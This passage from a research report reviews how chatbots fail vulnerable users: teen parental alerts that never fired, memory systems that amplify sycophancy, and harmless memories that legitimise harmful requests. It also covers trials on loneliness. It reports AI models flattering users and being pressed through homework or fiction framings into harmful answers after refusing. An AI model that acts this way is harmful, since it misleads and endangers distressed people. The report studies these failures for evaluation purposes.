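A third explanation, from OpenAI, is that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The company told the institute about this delay and has since added it to a help page. In Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), OpenAI says most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active, in which case the results can't establish whether alerts work as designed. The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer.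 Its director, Tom Siegel, replied in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several of the accounts linked for longer still gave no alert.

The strength of that reply depends on the number of accounts. If 13 accounts were linked for long enough and none produced an alert, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, an alert rate above about 21%. With only five accounts, the limit rises to 45%, so the system might still send alerts for two in five such teenagers. Either rate would be poor for a feature that parents rely on, but the five-account result is a much weaker finding than "no alerts" suggests.

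History may also matter only because a longer history contains more messages. The two heavily used accounts produced four alerts from 792 prompts that called for a crisis resource, or about one in 200. If each such prompt had that chance of causing an alert on any account, and the new accounts sent a total of 400, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no alert on the new accounts.

The British and Irish results are hard to reconcile with most of these explanations. Those accounts were new that month and contained few messages about suicide, yet the first alerts came within minutes, so an alert doesn't always require a long history. The American and Canadian accounts had also been linked for at least a day, so the three-hour rule doesn't explain why their parents got no alerts. OpenAI might apply different rules in different countries, but alerts reached the institute's testers in California.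 The company may also have changed the system after the institute published its findings on 7 October, a week before the center's test.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Testers would prepare three groups of accounts of the same age, one unused, one with a month of homework questions and one with a month of sensitive conversations. Once all the accounts had been linked to parents' accounts for a day, testers would send the same messages from each and check the parents' inboxes for a week. If alerts require a history of sensitive conversations, only the third group should produce them. If the system is just slow, all three groups should eventually produce them. A second set of accounts, linked for only an hour, would test OpenAI's explanation.

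Even then, testers would not know why an alert never arrived. The classifier may not have flagged the message, a reviewer may have decided not to contact the parent, or the email may not have been delivered. OpenAI can look up which of these happened for each test account.

The institute has ties that could bias it for or against OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation provides part of its funding, and OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media also sponsored California's Adam's Law, which requires parental alerts. The published dates, settings and prompt counts let readers check the institute's interpretation, parts of which the dates call into question.

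The center's researchers also judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers to the teenagers harmful, or 41%. They then spent up to 20 minutes pressing for a harmful answer to each of the other 71 questions, often by calling it homework or fiction, and succeeded with 49, which brought the total to 82%. A question counted as a failure after one harmful answer, however many refusals came before or after it, so more attempts could only raise the total. The center also defined harm broadly, including presenting dangerous behaviour as normal, according to Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un “adolescente”*. OpenAI objected that the method didn't reflect typical use. The results do show that the actual teen product, with its filters and instructions in place, often gave a harmful answer under pressure after first refusing.

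### What an auditor needs to record

Readers can interpret an audit only if they know which product the testers used. "ChatGPT" is too vague, since the website, a temporary chat and an API endpoint can behave differently. The auditor should record the interface, the model name on the screen, the subscription plan and every relevant setting, especially memory and parental controls. The age given at registration also matters. The institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Some of the prompts said the user was 13, but ChatGPT never switched those accounts to the teen version.

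Auditors need to record the date and time of each conversation, because the model may change during the audit. Repeating a small set of prompts at the beginning and end of the audit would help detect an update, but would miss one that affected only subjects those prompts don't cover. For alerts, auditors also need to record when the accounts were linked, when testers made each serious disclosure, and how long testers kept checking for a message.

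Auditors should record an account's age separately from its history, because a year-old account can contain only algebra questions and a two-day-old one can contain 200 messages about self-harm. If auditors reuse an account for different personas, the chatbot's memory may also carry details from one persona into the next, so they should keep a copy of the stored notes.

Testers who all work in one city can easily overlook regional differences. In the center's test, the two European accounts produced alerts and the two North American accounts did not. This could be chance, since if two of four accounts produce alerts at random, they will be the two European ones one time in six.

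Repeating the tests would show whether the pattern is real. Two alerts from four accounts are compatible with a true alert rate of about 7% to 93%. Ten alerts from twenty accounts would narrow the range to 27% to 73%, which is still too wide for a parent to learn much about the chance of receiving a warning.

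## Tests that span separate conversations

Most tests end when one conversation ends, so they can't show whether a chatbot would connect the three questions about a breakup, someone's gym and nightfall in a certain town if a user asked them in separate conversations. The answer depends first on what the product's memory carries over between sessions.

### What a new session can inherit

A new session may start with nothing from earlier ones, or with saved facts, a summary, or passages retrieved from old chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a product that can do all of these, depending on the user's plan and settings. An older version of the feature keeps a list of separate facts, and a newer one keeps updating a broader summary. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a fact saved from it, so the fact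 can remain without the conversation that explained it.

If a chatbot keeps no memory between conversations, it has no access to earlier warning signs. Starting without that memory may also interrupt a delusional spiral, but some users carry the spiral into the new conversation themselves. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, participants devised rituals and coded messages to transfer the memory of "their" chatbot to a new session and to check that it was still the same chatbot.

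Saved facts can go out of date. In an example from *MemEvoBench* (2026), a user with a history of anxiety reports sleeping little without feeling tired and talking "a mile a minute" in productive bursts. These can be signs of mania, but the chatbot still treats the user as anxious and offers the same coping strategies. A chatbot can also cause harm by recalling past reassurance and using it to play down new symptoms.

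A summary can be accurate and still leave out the one sentence that mattered. For example, "Going through a divorce, looking for work" could accurately describe a man but omit that he once wrote that his children would be better off without him.

Retrieval often selects old passages that resemble the new message. A question about when it gets dark in a certain town does not much resemble a message about a breakup, so the software may never retrieve one in response to the other. But if the retired engineer with the licence plates asks about his theory again, the closest matches will be the passages where the chatbot encouraged it.

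### Saved facts that distort an answer

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how saved facts affect the answers of 18 models. Each test case has 4 to 16 invented facts about a user and one new message. The software puts the facts into the model's instructions, much as ChatGPT does.

The researchers looked for two kinds of failure. One is leakage between topics, where an irrelevant fact shapes the answer. In one case, a user asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration, and chatbots bring up a fear of deep water that the user developed after nearly drowning. The other is sycophancy caused by memory, where the answer leans towards a stored belief even though the question calls for a neutral reply. To give an invented example, a user whose notes record a distrust of banks might ask how people usually save for retirement and get an answer that leaves banks out.

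Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cases and revised them over many rounds, while a search program favoured versions that made three other models fail. The researchers tried the best cases on three further models and read all the cases that remained. They kept 200 cases for each type of failure and added 100 in which a good answer requires a memory. Every model answered each leakage and sycophancy case three times. A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5, and a case counted as failed if any of its three answers scored 3 or worse.

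When one failure in three attempts counts as a failure, the median failure rate across the models was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. On a single attempt, the medians were 28% and 87%. The table gives the single-attempt rate first and the any-of-three rate second.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Didn't fully use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% / 4% | 36% / 59% | 23% |
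| GPT-4o | 7% / 13% | 69.5% / 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% / 18% | 76% / 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% / 59.5% | 95.5% / 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55% / 86% | 99% / 100% | 5% |

GPT-4o's low leakage is less impressive because the model often ignored memories it should have used. Claude Opus 4.5 used helpful memories while leaking little, but it was still highly sycophantic.

These rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that models fail. The judge model also made mistakes. A human annotator checked 50 of its sycophancy ratings, and the published accuracy figures imply that it had flagged as sycophantic 5 of the 19 answers the annotator found acceptable. Such errors accumulate over the three attempts at each case.

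Two control experiments suggest that the effect is still real. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave models another user's memories, sycophancy fell from 59–100% to 6–42%, depending on the model. If the judge had wrongly flagged a quarter of all acceptable answers, the rate could not have been as low as 6%. When they removed the memories, about 30% of cases still failed on average. Some of these failures may be ordinary sycophancy, and some may come from the judge, which was still given the memories and could mistake a coincidence for agreement.

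Rewording the questions, changing the general instructions or placing three to five user messages in one conversation made little difference to either failure. When the software passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models failed 97% of the cases that required a memory, up from 20%. Using a second model to choose the relevant memories reduced leakage to 31% but hardly affected sycophancy. A filter strict enough to exclude a user's false beliefs would probably also exclude a warning sign from three weeks earlier.

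### Short profiles and full histories

Real chat histories produce the same effect in some models. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 US students to use a study chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

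Each model replied under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short profile that a language model wrote from that history. The changes in the table are regression estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
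| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that this effect came more from the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile than from the facts in it.

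Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested the instructions and the notes separately. They simulated short chats in which a user expresses a misconception or a dubious moral rule, then asked the model a related question with an accepted answer. The model saw either the full chat or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer after answering correctly without any context.

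On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases with the full chat, 18.1% with notes from Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On science and medical questions, it switched in fewer than 4% of cases under every condition, so a test limited to factual questions would have found almost no switching. The moral results may overstate the problem a little, because a model could take a stored moral rule as the standard the user wants it to apply.

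Average sycophancy on moral questions was 31.2% with the notes and the instructions for memories. It fell to 20.0% when the notes came with the instructions for an ordinary chat, and to 21.4% when the full chat replaced the notes but the memory instructions stayed. The notes and the instructions therefore seem to matter about equally.

The notes do harm because they tend to record what the user believes and omit the chatbot's objection. Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the chatbot had supported the user's view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). Zep's notes appear to retain some of what the chatbot said, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the chatbot had criticised the view. Mem0's rate fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake, but someone in a delusional spiral is unlikely to do that.

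A chatbot could therefore pass a single-session test by gently disputing a user's delusion, and the memory system could then save the delusion without the reply. Summaries that covered both sides of the chat reduced Mem0's rate from 41.0% to 12.8% at about the same length. Summaries did harm in *Lost in Delusion*, but there the software added them to the full conversation rather than using them in place of notes.

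### Harmless memories and harmful requests

Memories can also make a dangerous request look innocent. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful requests to five models with and without three harmless memories about a simulated user. In one example, a model given the memory that the user likes hiking misinterprets a malicious request as a question about campfires and answers it.

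GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of requests when it had no memories and 24.5% to 29.3% when it did, depending on the memory system. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate for self-harm requests rose from 1% to between 20% and 40%. When Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations about one theme, such as depression or money trouble, GPT-4o's rate increased mainly for requests related to that theme. In another experiment, they phrased the requests to fit each user's life, and the rate increased most for a woman who had lost close family and friends and relied on the chatbot for emotional support. If real products behave this way, memory weakens refusals most for some of the people who most need them.

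The effect can also go the other way. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents tended to refuse more harmful tasks and complete fewer of them when they saw a short biography of the user, whether or not it mentioned a mental health condition, though they also became less useful. The results may differ because a biography describes the user, while a memory of a hiking trip supplies a reason for the request. The two studies also used different tasks.

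In both, each harmful request is recognisable on its own, so neither tests whether a model notices a risk that becomes visible only across sessions. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) comes closer, although its subject is privacy. Its 288 synthetic cases scatter clues to a sensitive fact over several sessions, none of which reveals it alone. With each of the six memory systems tested, the model sometimes combined the clues and stated the fact. That is a privacy failure, but a chatbot would need the same ability to connect the breakup, the gym and the nightfall.

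### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's safety summaries, announced in May 2026, are a separate memory for signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier conversations, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps the notes for "a limited time" but does not say how many days. The limit matters because warning signs can develop over months, as Adam Raine's parents say they did from December to April. If notes expired after 30 days, most of that history would have been gone by April.

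The summaries stay active when a user turns memory off, and OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that even a temporary chat without personalisation may use safety information from earlier conversations.

In tests that spanned several conversations, OpenAI found that safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It did not publish the starting or final rates. If 20% of responses about self-harm were safe before the change, a 39% improvement would raise that to 27.8%, and about 72% would still fail. If 70% were safe before, the rate would rise to 97.3%, and fewer than 3% would fail.

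Since no rate can exceed 100%, the percentages imply that before the change, at most 72% of responses were safe in the self-harm tests (100 ÷ 1.39) and at most 66% in the tests about harm to others. At least 28% and 34% were unsafe. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the maximum safe rates were lower still. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary users.

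OpenAI has reported such results more fully before. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores for two versions of GPT-5, and the share of acceptable responses in its mental health test rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. Because it gives both scores, readers can see that about 7% of responses still failed, despite an improvement of 239%. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) can't supply the missing rates, because OpenAI ran them on the model without the product's safeguards. The model is also out of date, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* announced its replacements three months after the summaries came out.

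OpenAI also rated the summaries themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average doesn't show how many summaries had serious errors. It would be about the same if two-thirds scored 4 and the rest 5, or if one in six scored 1 and the rest 5. A summary that wrongly records a suicide attempt could affect every sensitive conversation until it expires. The scores also don't measure how often the system missed a warning sign and wrote no summary.

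In everyday chats, people showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries do little harm to most conversations. This result is weaker evidence about people whose harmless messages resemble a crisis.

### Following one person through eight sessions

*REACH-LC* proposes testing chatbots over several sessions, at first in psychiatry for older people. Experts would agree on the criteria through repeated rounds of questionnaires and then test them in a pilot study. The measures include how promptly a chatbot escalates a case when it should, which few other tests record. The proposal contains no results and doesn't specify the number of sessions, the memory settings or a comparison group.

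A more specific design could follow one simulated person, Daniel, through eight sessions over four simulated weeks. Most are about his job search, his bicycle and what to cook. In session 2, while asking for help with a cover letter, he mentions that since the divorce he has thought his children would be better off without him. In session 7, nearly three weeks later, he asks for help writing a letter for each child to open at 18 and making a list of his accounts for his sister. Either a careful father or someone planning suicide might make these requests. In session 8 he asks for a pasta recipe, which tests whether the chatbot carries any concern into unrelated subjects.

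A second simulated person, the twin, sends the same messages, except that in session 2 he writes that his children would be better off if he lived nearer their school. The graders, who don't know which man they are reading about, record whether the chatbot's reply in session 7 asks about suicide or otherwise checks that he is safe. Such a check counts as a success for Daniel and a false alarm for the twin. False alarms matter because people like the twin far outnumber people like Daniel.

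The twin has to match Daniel's messages in length as well as subject. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes an older dataset in which every risky conversation had three user messages and every safe one had one, so a program could have sorted them perfectly just by counting messages.

The tester runs both men with memory off, with memory on, and with memory replaced by a full transcript of the earlier sessions. Turning memory off in ChatGPT leaves the safety summaries on, so the tester should add a fourth condition for ChatGPT, an unused account that receives only the messages from session 7. Suppose 100 runs of each combination gave these invented results.

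| Condition | Chatbot checks on Daniel | Chatbot checks on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Unused account, session 7 only | 10% | 10% |
| Memory off | 25% | 10% |
| Memory on | 40% | 15% |
| Full transcript | 80% | 20% |

The unused account shows how often the request alone prompts a check. With memory off, the two men's requests are identical, so the gap between 25% and 10% means that some information from session 2 still reached the chatbot, probably in a safety summary. Turning memory on adds 15 points for Daniel and 5 for the twin. Most of Daniel's increase is therefore a response to the warning sign, and the rest is extra caution towards anyone with that kind of history.

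With the full transcript, the chatbot checks on Daniel in 80% of runs, compared with 40% with memory on. The model can usually recognise the risk when it has the full transcript, so the lower rate points to a fault in the memory. If the rate had been 40% with the transcript too, better memory would probably not have helped, and the developer would need to work on the model. A transcript also makes the context much longer, which can itself change a model's behaviour. The twin's transcript is just as long, so the increase in checks on him from 10% to 20% roughly shows how much of the extra caution comes from length and ordinary history.

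To find the fault, the tester can use the method from *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* and check in turn whether the software stored Daniel's remark, whether it put the remark into the context of session 7, and whether the reply took account of it. Outsiders can make all these checks on a memory system they run themselves. In ChatGPT they can see only part of this process, because the memory summary and the list of sources under a reply may each be incomplete.

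Each run in the app also needs its own account, so the memory-on and memory-off conditions alone take 400 accounts. The accounts should all be the same age, because the audit of parental alerts was complicated by the difficulty of separating the effects of an account's age from those of its history. A tester using the API can label the sessions with invented dates and finish in an afternoon, but a four-week test in the app takes four weeks because the safety summaries expire in real time. All the conditions should run in parallel so that a model update affects them equally.

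A broader test would use dozens of people with different warning signs and vary the gap between the sign and the request from a day to several months. If checks dropped sharply at a particular gap, that would suggest how long OpenAI keeps its summaries.

Daniel's messages also follow a script, so he reveals the same things whether or not the chatbot remembers him. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial with real people, the number of personal details participants shared per session grew slightly faster when the model had memory. If the same happens in ordinary use, a chatbot with memory will have more warning signs to detect but also more of the user's beliefs to repeat, and tests with scripted users can't show which effect matters more.

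## Experiments with people over days, weeks and months

Researchers have to study people to find out whether chatbots change them, and the most reliable method is to assign each person a chatbot at random.

Suppose 2,000 volunteers join a trial that randomly gives half of them a chatbot that flatters and the other half one that doesn't. At the start, the two halves are about equally lonely, about equally likely to be going through a divorce, and similar in ways that nobody measured. If one half is lonelier a month later by more than chance would explain, the difference between the chatbots caused it. Transcripts can't support that conclusion, however bad the replies look, because they don't show how the same month would have gone with a different chatbot.

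A trial's result depends on what the researchers compare. A trial that compares a warm chatbot with a cold one can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. Several findings that seem to conflict come from trials with different comparison groups.

### Nine versions of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which MIT and OpenAI researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining one of three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

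In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice users ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users. They also reported that people assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than people who could choose their own. In a later abstract, they reported no significant effect of any assigned condition.

The first analysis's method may explain the change. It compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, but the voice itself made people talk for longer. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice, so six minutes was typical for the expressive voice but high for text. If people who typed for six minutes were having a harder month than most, the voice would look protective even if it protected no one.

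All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of ChatGPT itself. Loneliness and time with other people fell slightly overall, but the season could have caused both changes. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, compared with the 3.7 hours that Adam Raine's parents describe.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They altered the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". They used five settings from −1 to +1, with the unaltered model at zero. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have lived experiences, while the least relationship-seeking version was formal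 and impersonal.

The study assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. It also randomized whether they discussed their own wellbeing or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. Most outcomes use a scale from 0 to 100, but the health results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores are spread.

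| Outcome | Warm compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful the chatbot was | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
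| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD, no clear difference |

The warm chatbot lost much of its appeal over the month, but sadness at the end of the week grew. A warmth setting of 0.5 produced the most attachment, and some people disliked the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical commercial model released in 2025 would score about 0.28 on their scale. Memory had little effect on most outcomes, although people saw a chatbot with memory as slightly more of a friend.

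The researchers also found that 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because sorting people by whether each of two measures rose or fell would put about a quarter of them in each group even if all the changes were random. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

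Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. In this group, a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on their intention to seek AI companionship. A trial with a single session would have missed an effect that appeared after four weeks of use.

People who discussed their own wellbeing for four weeks ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 SD). The personal conversations may not have done harm, because compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group improved and the wellbeing group stayed about the same. But people weren't randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them, so this comparison is weaker.

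### Flattery and other people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. People may also act on a chatbot's advice. *Tailored to you* cites a study in which participants talked with a chatbot for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

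*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including 1,364 in a three-week trial. The trial randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters that involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

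People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their contact with other people than those who used the neutral one. Their average was 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 for the neutral group, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20). Their time with others did not change relative to the neutral group. They were almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

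Satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Three of the trial's four main outcomes (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself) did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral versions. Chatbot users reported their satisfaction during the trial, but the group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys. The difference in satisfaction could therefore mean that flattery lowered it or that the neutral chatbot raised it.

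Ibrahim and colleagues ran an extra study of 1,099 people. Participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one. This result is in tension with Cheng's, though the two teams asked somewhat different questions. A neutral chatbot is also a demanding comparison. When flattery is instead compared with a chatbot that challenges the user, some of its apparent harm may be the benefit of being contradicted.

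### Two weeks without AI

The most direct evidence on ordinary use comes from an experiment that took AI away from regular users. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked for messages sent from other devices.

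Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group. That would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly. Some participants wrote that they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from a chatbot. This suggests that even someone who uses ChatGPT only for recipes may lose some contact with other people.

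The effect is small, and there are reasons for caution. People knew which group they were in, and all of them had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The final survey was completed by 86% of the 14-day group and 74% of the one-day group, whose bonus was $5.71 instead of $80. If contented people in the one-day group were especially likely to drop out, the group would look lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for uneven dropout and got similar estimates, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

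The researchers had also planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. When a trial is too small to reliably detect an effect, a statistically significant result tends to overstate the effect's true size. Repeating the trial with several thousand people would be valuable.

Two weeks after the trial, loneliness differed between the groups by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who responded. By then the groups' recorded use of ChatGPT no longer differed significantly, although the 14-day group said they used AI less. If the lasting effect is real, it may come from renewed contact with other people.

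### Trials in which people felt better

Chatbots built to deliver therapy have the best evidence of benefit. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of programs that teach people to question and change unhelpful thoughts. It found consistent short-term falls in depression and mixed results for anxiety. In an early trial, students who used one of these programs, Woebot, for two weeks improved more on depression than students who received only information (d ≈ 0.44), but anxiety didn't differ significantly between the groups.

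Companion chatbots can also make lonely people feel less lonely. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes five experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which people who started out lonelier felt less lonely after using one. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* covers a longer study, in which users of the companion app Replika were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months. The Replika users followed a plan that included regular deep conversations and psychological assessments, so the benefit may not extend to people who use the app as they please.

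UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students texted a random fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

The relief people feel right after a conversation may also be short-lived. In Kirk's trial, the warm chatbot improved people's mood immediately after each session, but this benefit shrank over the month, and the trial found no effect on their emotional health.

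*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) shows why a comparison group matters. One month after a single chatbot session, participants' distress had fallen by 9.84 points, compared with 7.26 in the control group, so about three-quarters of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The chatbot group's advantage (d = 0.26) was smaller than at seven days. That decrease could be chance, because among people who answered both times, the two groups' changes between those dates didn't differ significantly.

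Results for older adults also differ between studies with and without control groups. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* pools before-and-after measurements and reports that loneliness fell to some degree in all ten studies that measured it. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three randomised trials with 190 people and reports no significant reduction in loneliness compared with control groups. Before-and-after measurements can overstate the benefit because people often join a study when they feel unusually bad and then improve without help. But the estimate from the randomised trials is too imprecise to refute the before-and-after results, since it is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

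*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma, 2026) also measured change within the same people, over their first four weeks with the mental health chatbot Ash. Two of the authors are affiliated with Slingshot AI. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate Ash's effect from the recovery that often follows a decision to seek help.

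### Assigned use and chosen use

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants were not randomly assigned different amounts of daily use, so this result does not show that heavier use caused these outcomes.

A participant's father might go into hospital in the second week of a study. The participant stops seeing friends, feels lonely and talks to ChatGPT late into the night. By the end of the month he is a heavy user with a high loneliness score, but the chatbot may have made his month better or worse, or had no effect. Adjusting for how lonely he was at the start doesn't account for this, because his father was still well then.

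Two randomised results are weak evidence against a simple link between minutes of use and harm. People given the expressive voice talked for 42% longer than those given text, yet the later analysis found no significantly worse outcomes. The difference was less than two minutes a day, however, and the voice may have had benefits that hid a small harm. In Zhao's trial, heavy daily users gained no more from stopping than light users did. People who had held an account for longer did gain more, which would make sense if the effect came from habits built up over months.

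Longer studies can at least establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Hedrih (2026) explains in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots for company, and that this use may in turn have made them lonelier. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), the researchers also tracked major events such as breakups and moves. This makes the result more convincing, but tracking events might miss gradual changes such as a slowly failing marriage.

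Assigned use has the opposite problem, because it includes people who would not have chosen a chatbot. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Among the 944 people in the main analysis, those who wanted the AI and got it enjoyed the conversation most. People who wanted a human but got the AI generally rated it no better than others rated a human, even though a judge model scored its replies as equally empathetic. A trial that assigns a chatbot to everyone may therefore underestimate both how much it helps people who seek it out and, if they come back every night, how much it harms them.

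After five minutes of conversation, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Based on the group sizes, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had preferred the AI beforehand. Shi and colleagues take the later gap as evidence that using AI for support leads people to use it more. But most of that gap came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again, perhaps because they found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected.

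Shi and colleagues also analysed preferences in the 28-day trial with OpenAI. Daily conversations in that trial did shift people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

### People missing from the trials

The trials by Fang, Kirk, Ibrahim and Zhao all studied adults in Britain or the United States. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that 13% of people under 18 have used chatbots for mental health advice. Teenagers usually need a parent's permission to join a trial, and those who confide in a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents are the least likely to ask for it. Trials in English also can't show how a chatbot affects people who use it in Hindi or Swahili, and its safeguards may work differently in those languages.

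These trials probably include people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, but too few to study. If one user in 1,000 is in a manic episode, a trial the size of Kirk's would include about two. Even if the chatbot harmed such people severely, lowering their emotional health by two standard deviations (SD), the group average would fall by only 0.002 SD, and Kirk's estimate had a margin of error of ±0.05 SD. A trial can therefore find no average effect even when the chatbot badly harms a few participants.

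Recruiting more vulnerable people would make such harm easier to detect, but it would be unethical to expose them to a flattering chatbot. Even in Kirk's trial of the general population, participants could press a "Report Harm" button in every conversation and received information about relationships with AI at the end. They used the button only to report technical problems.

### Trials that researchers could still run

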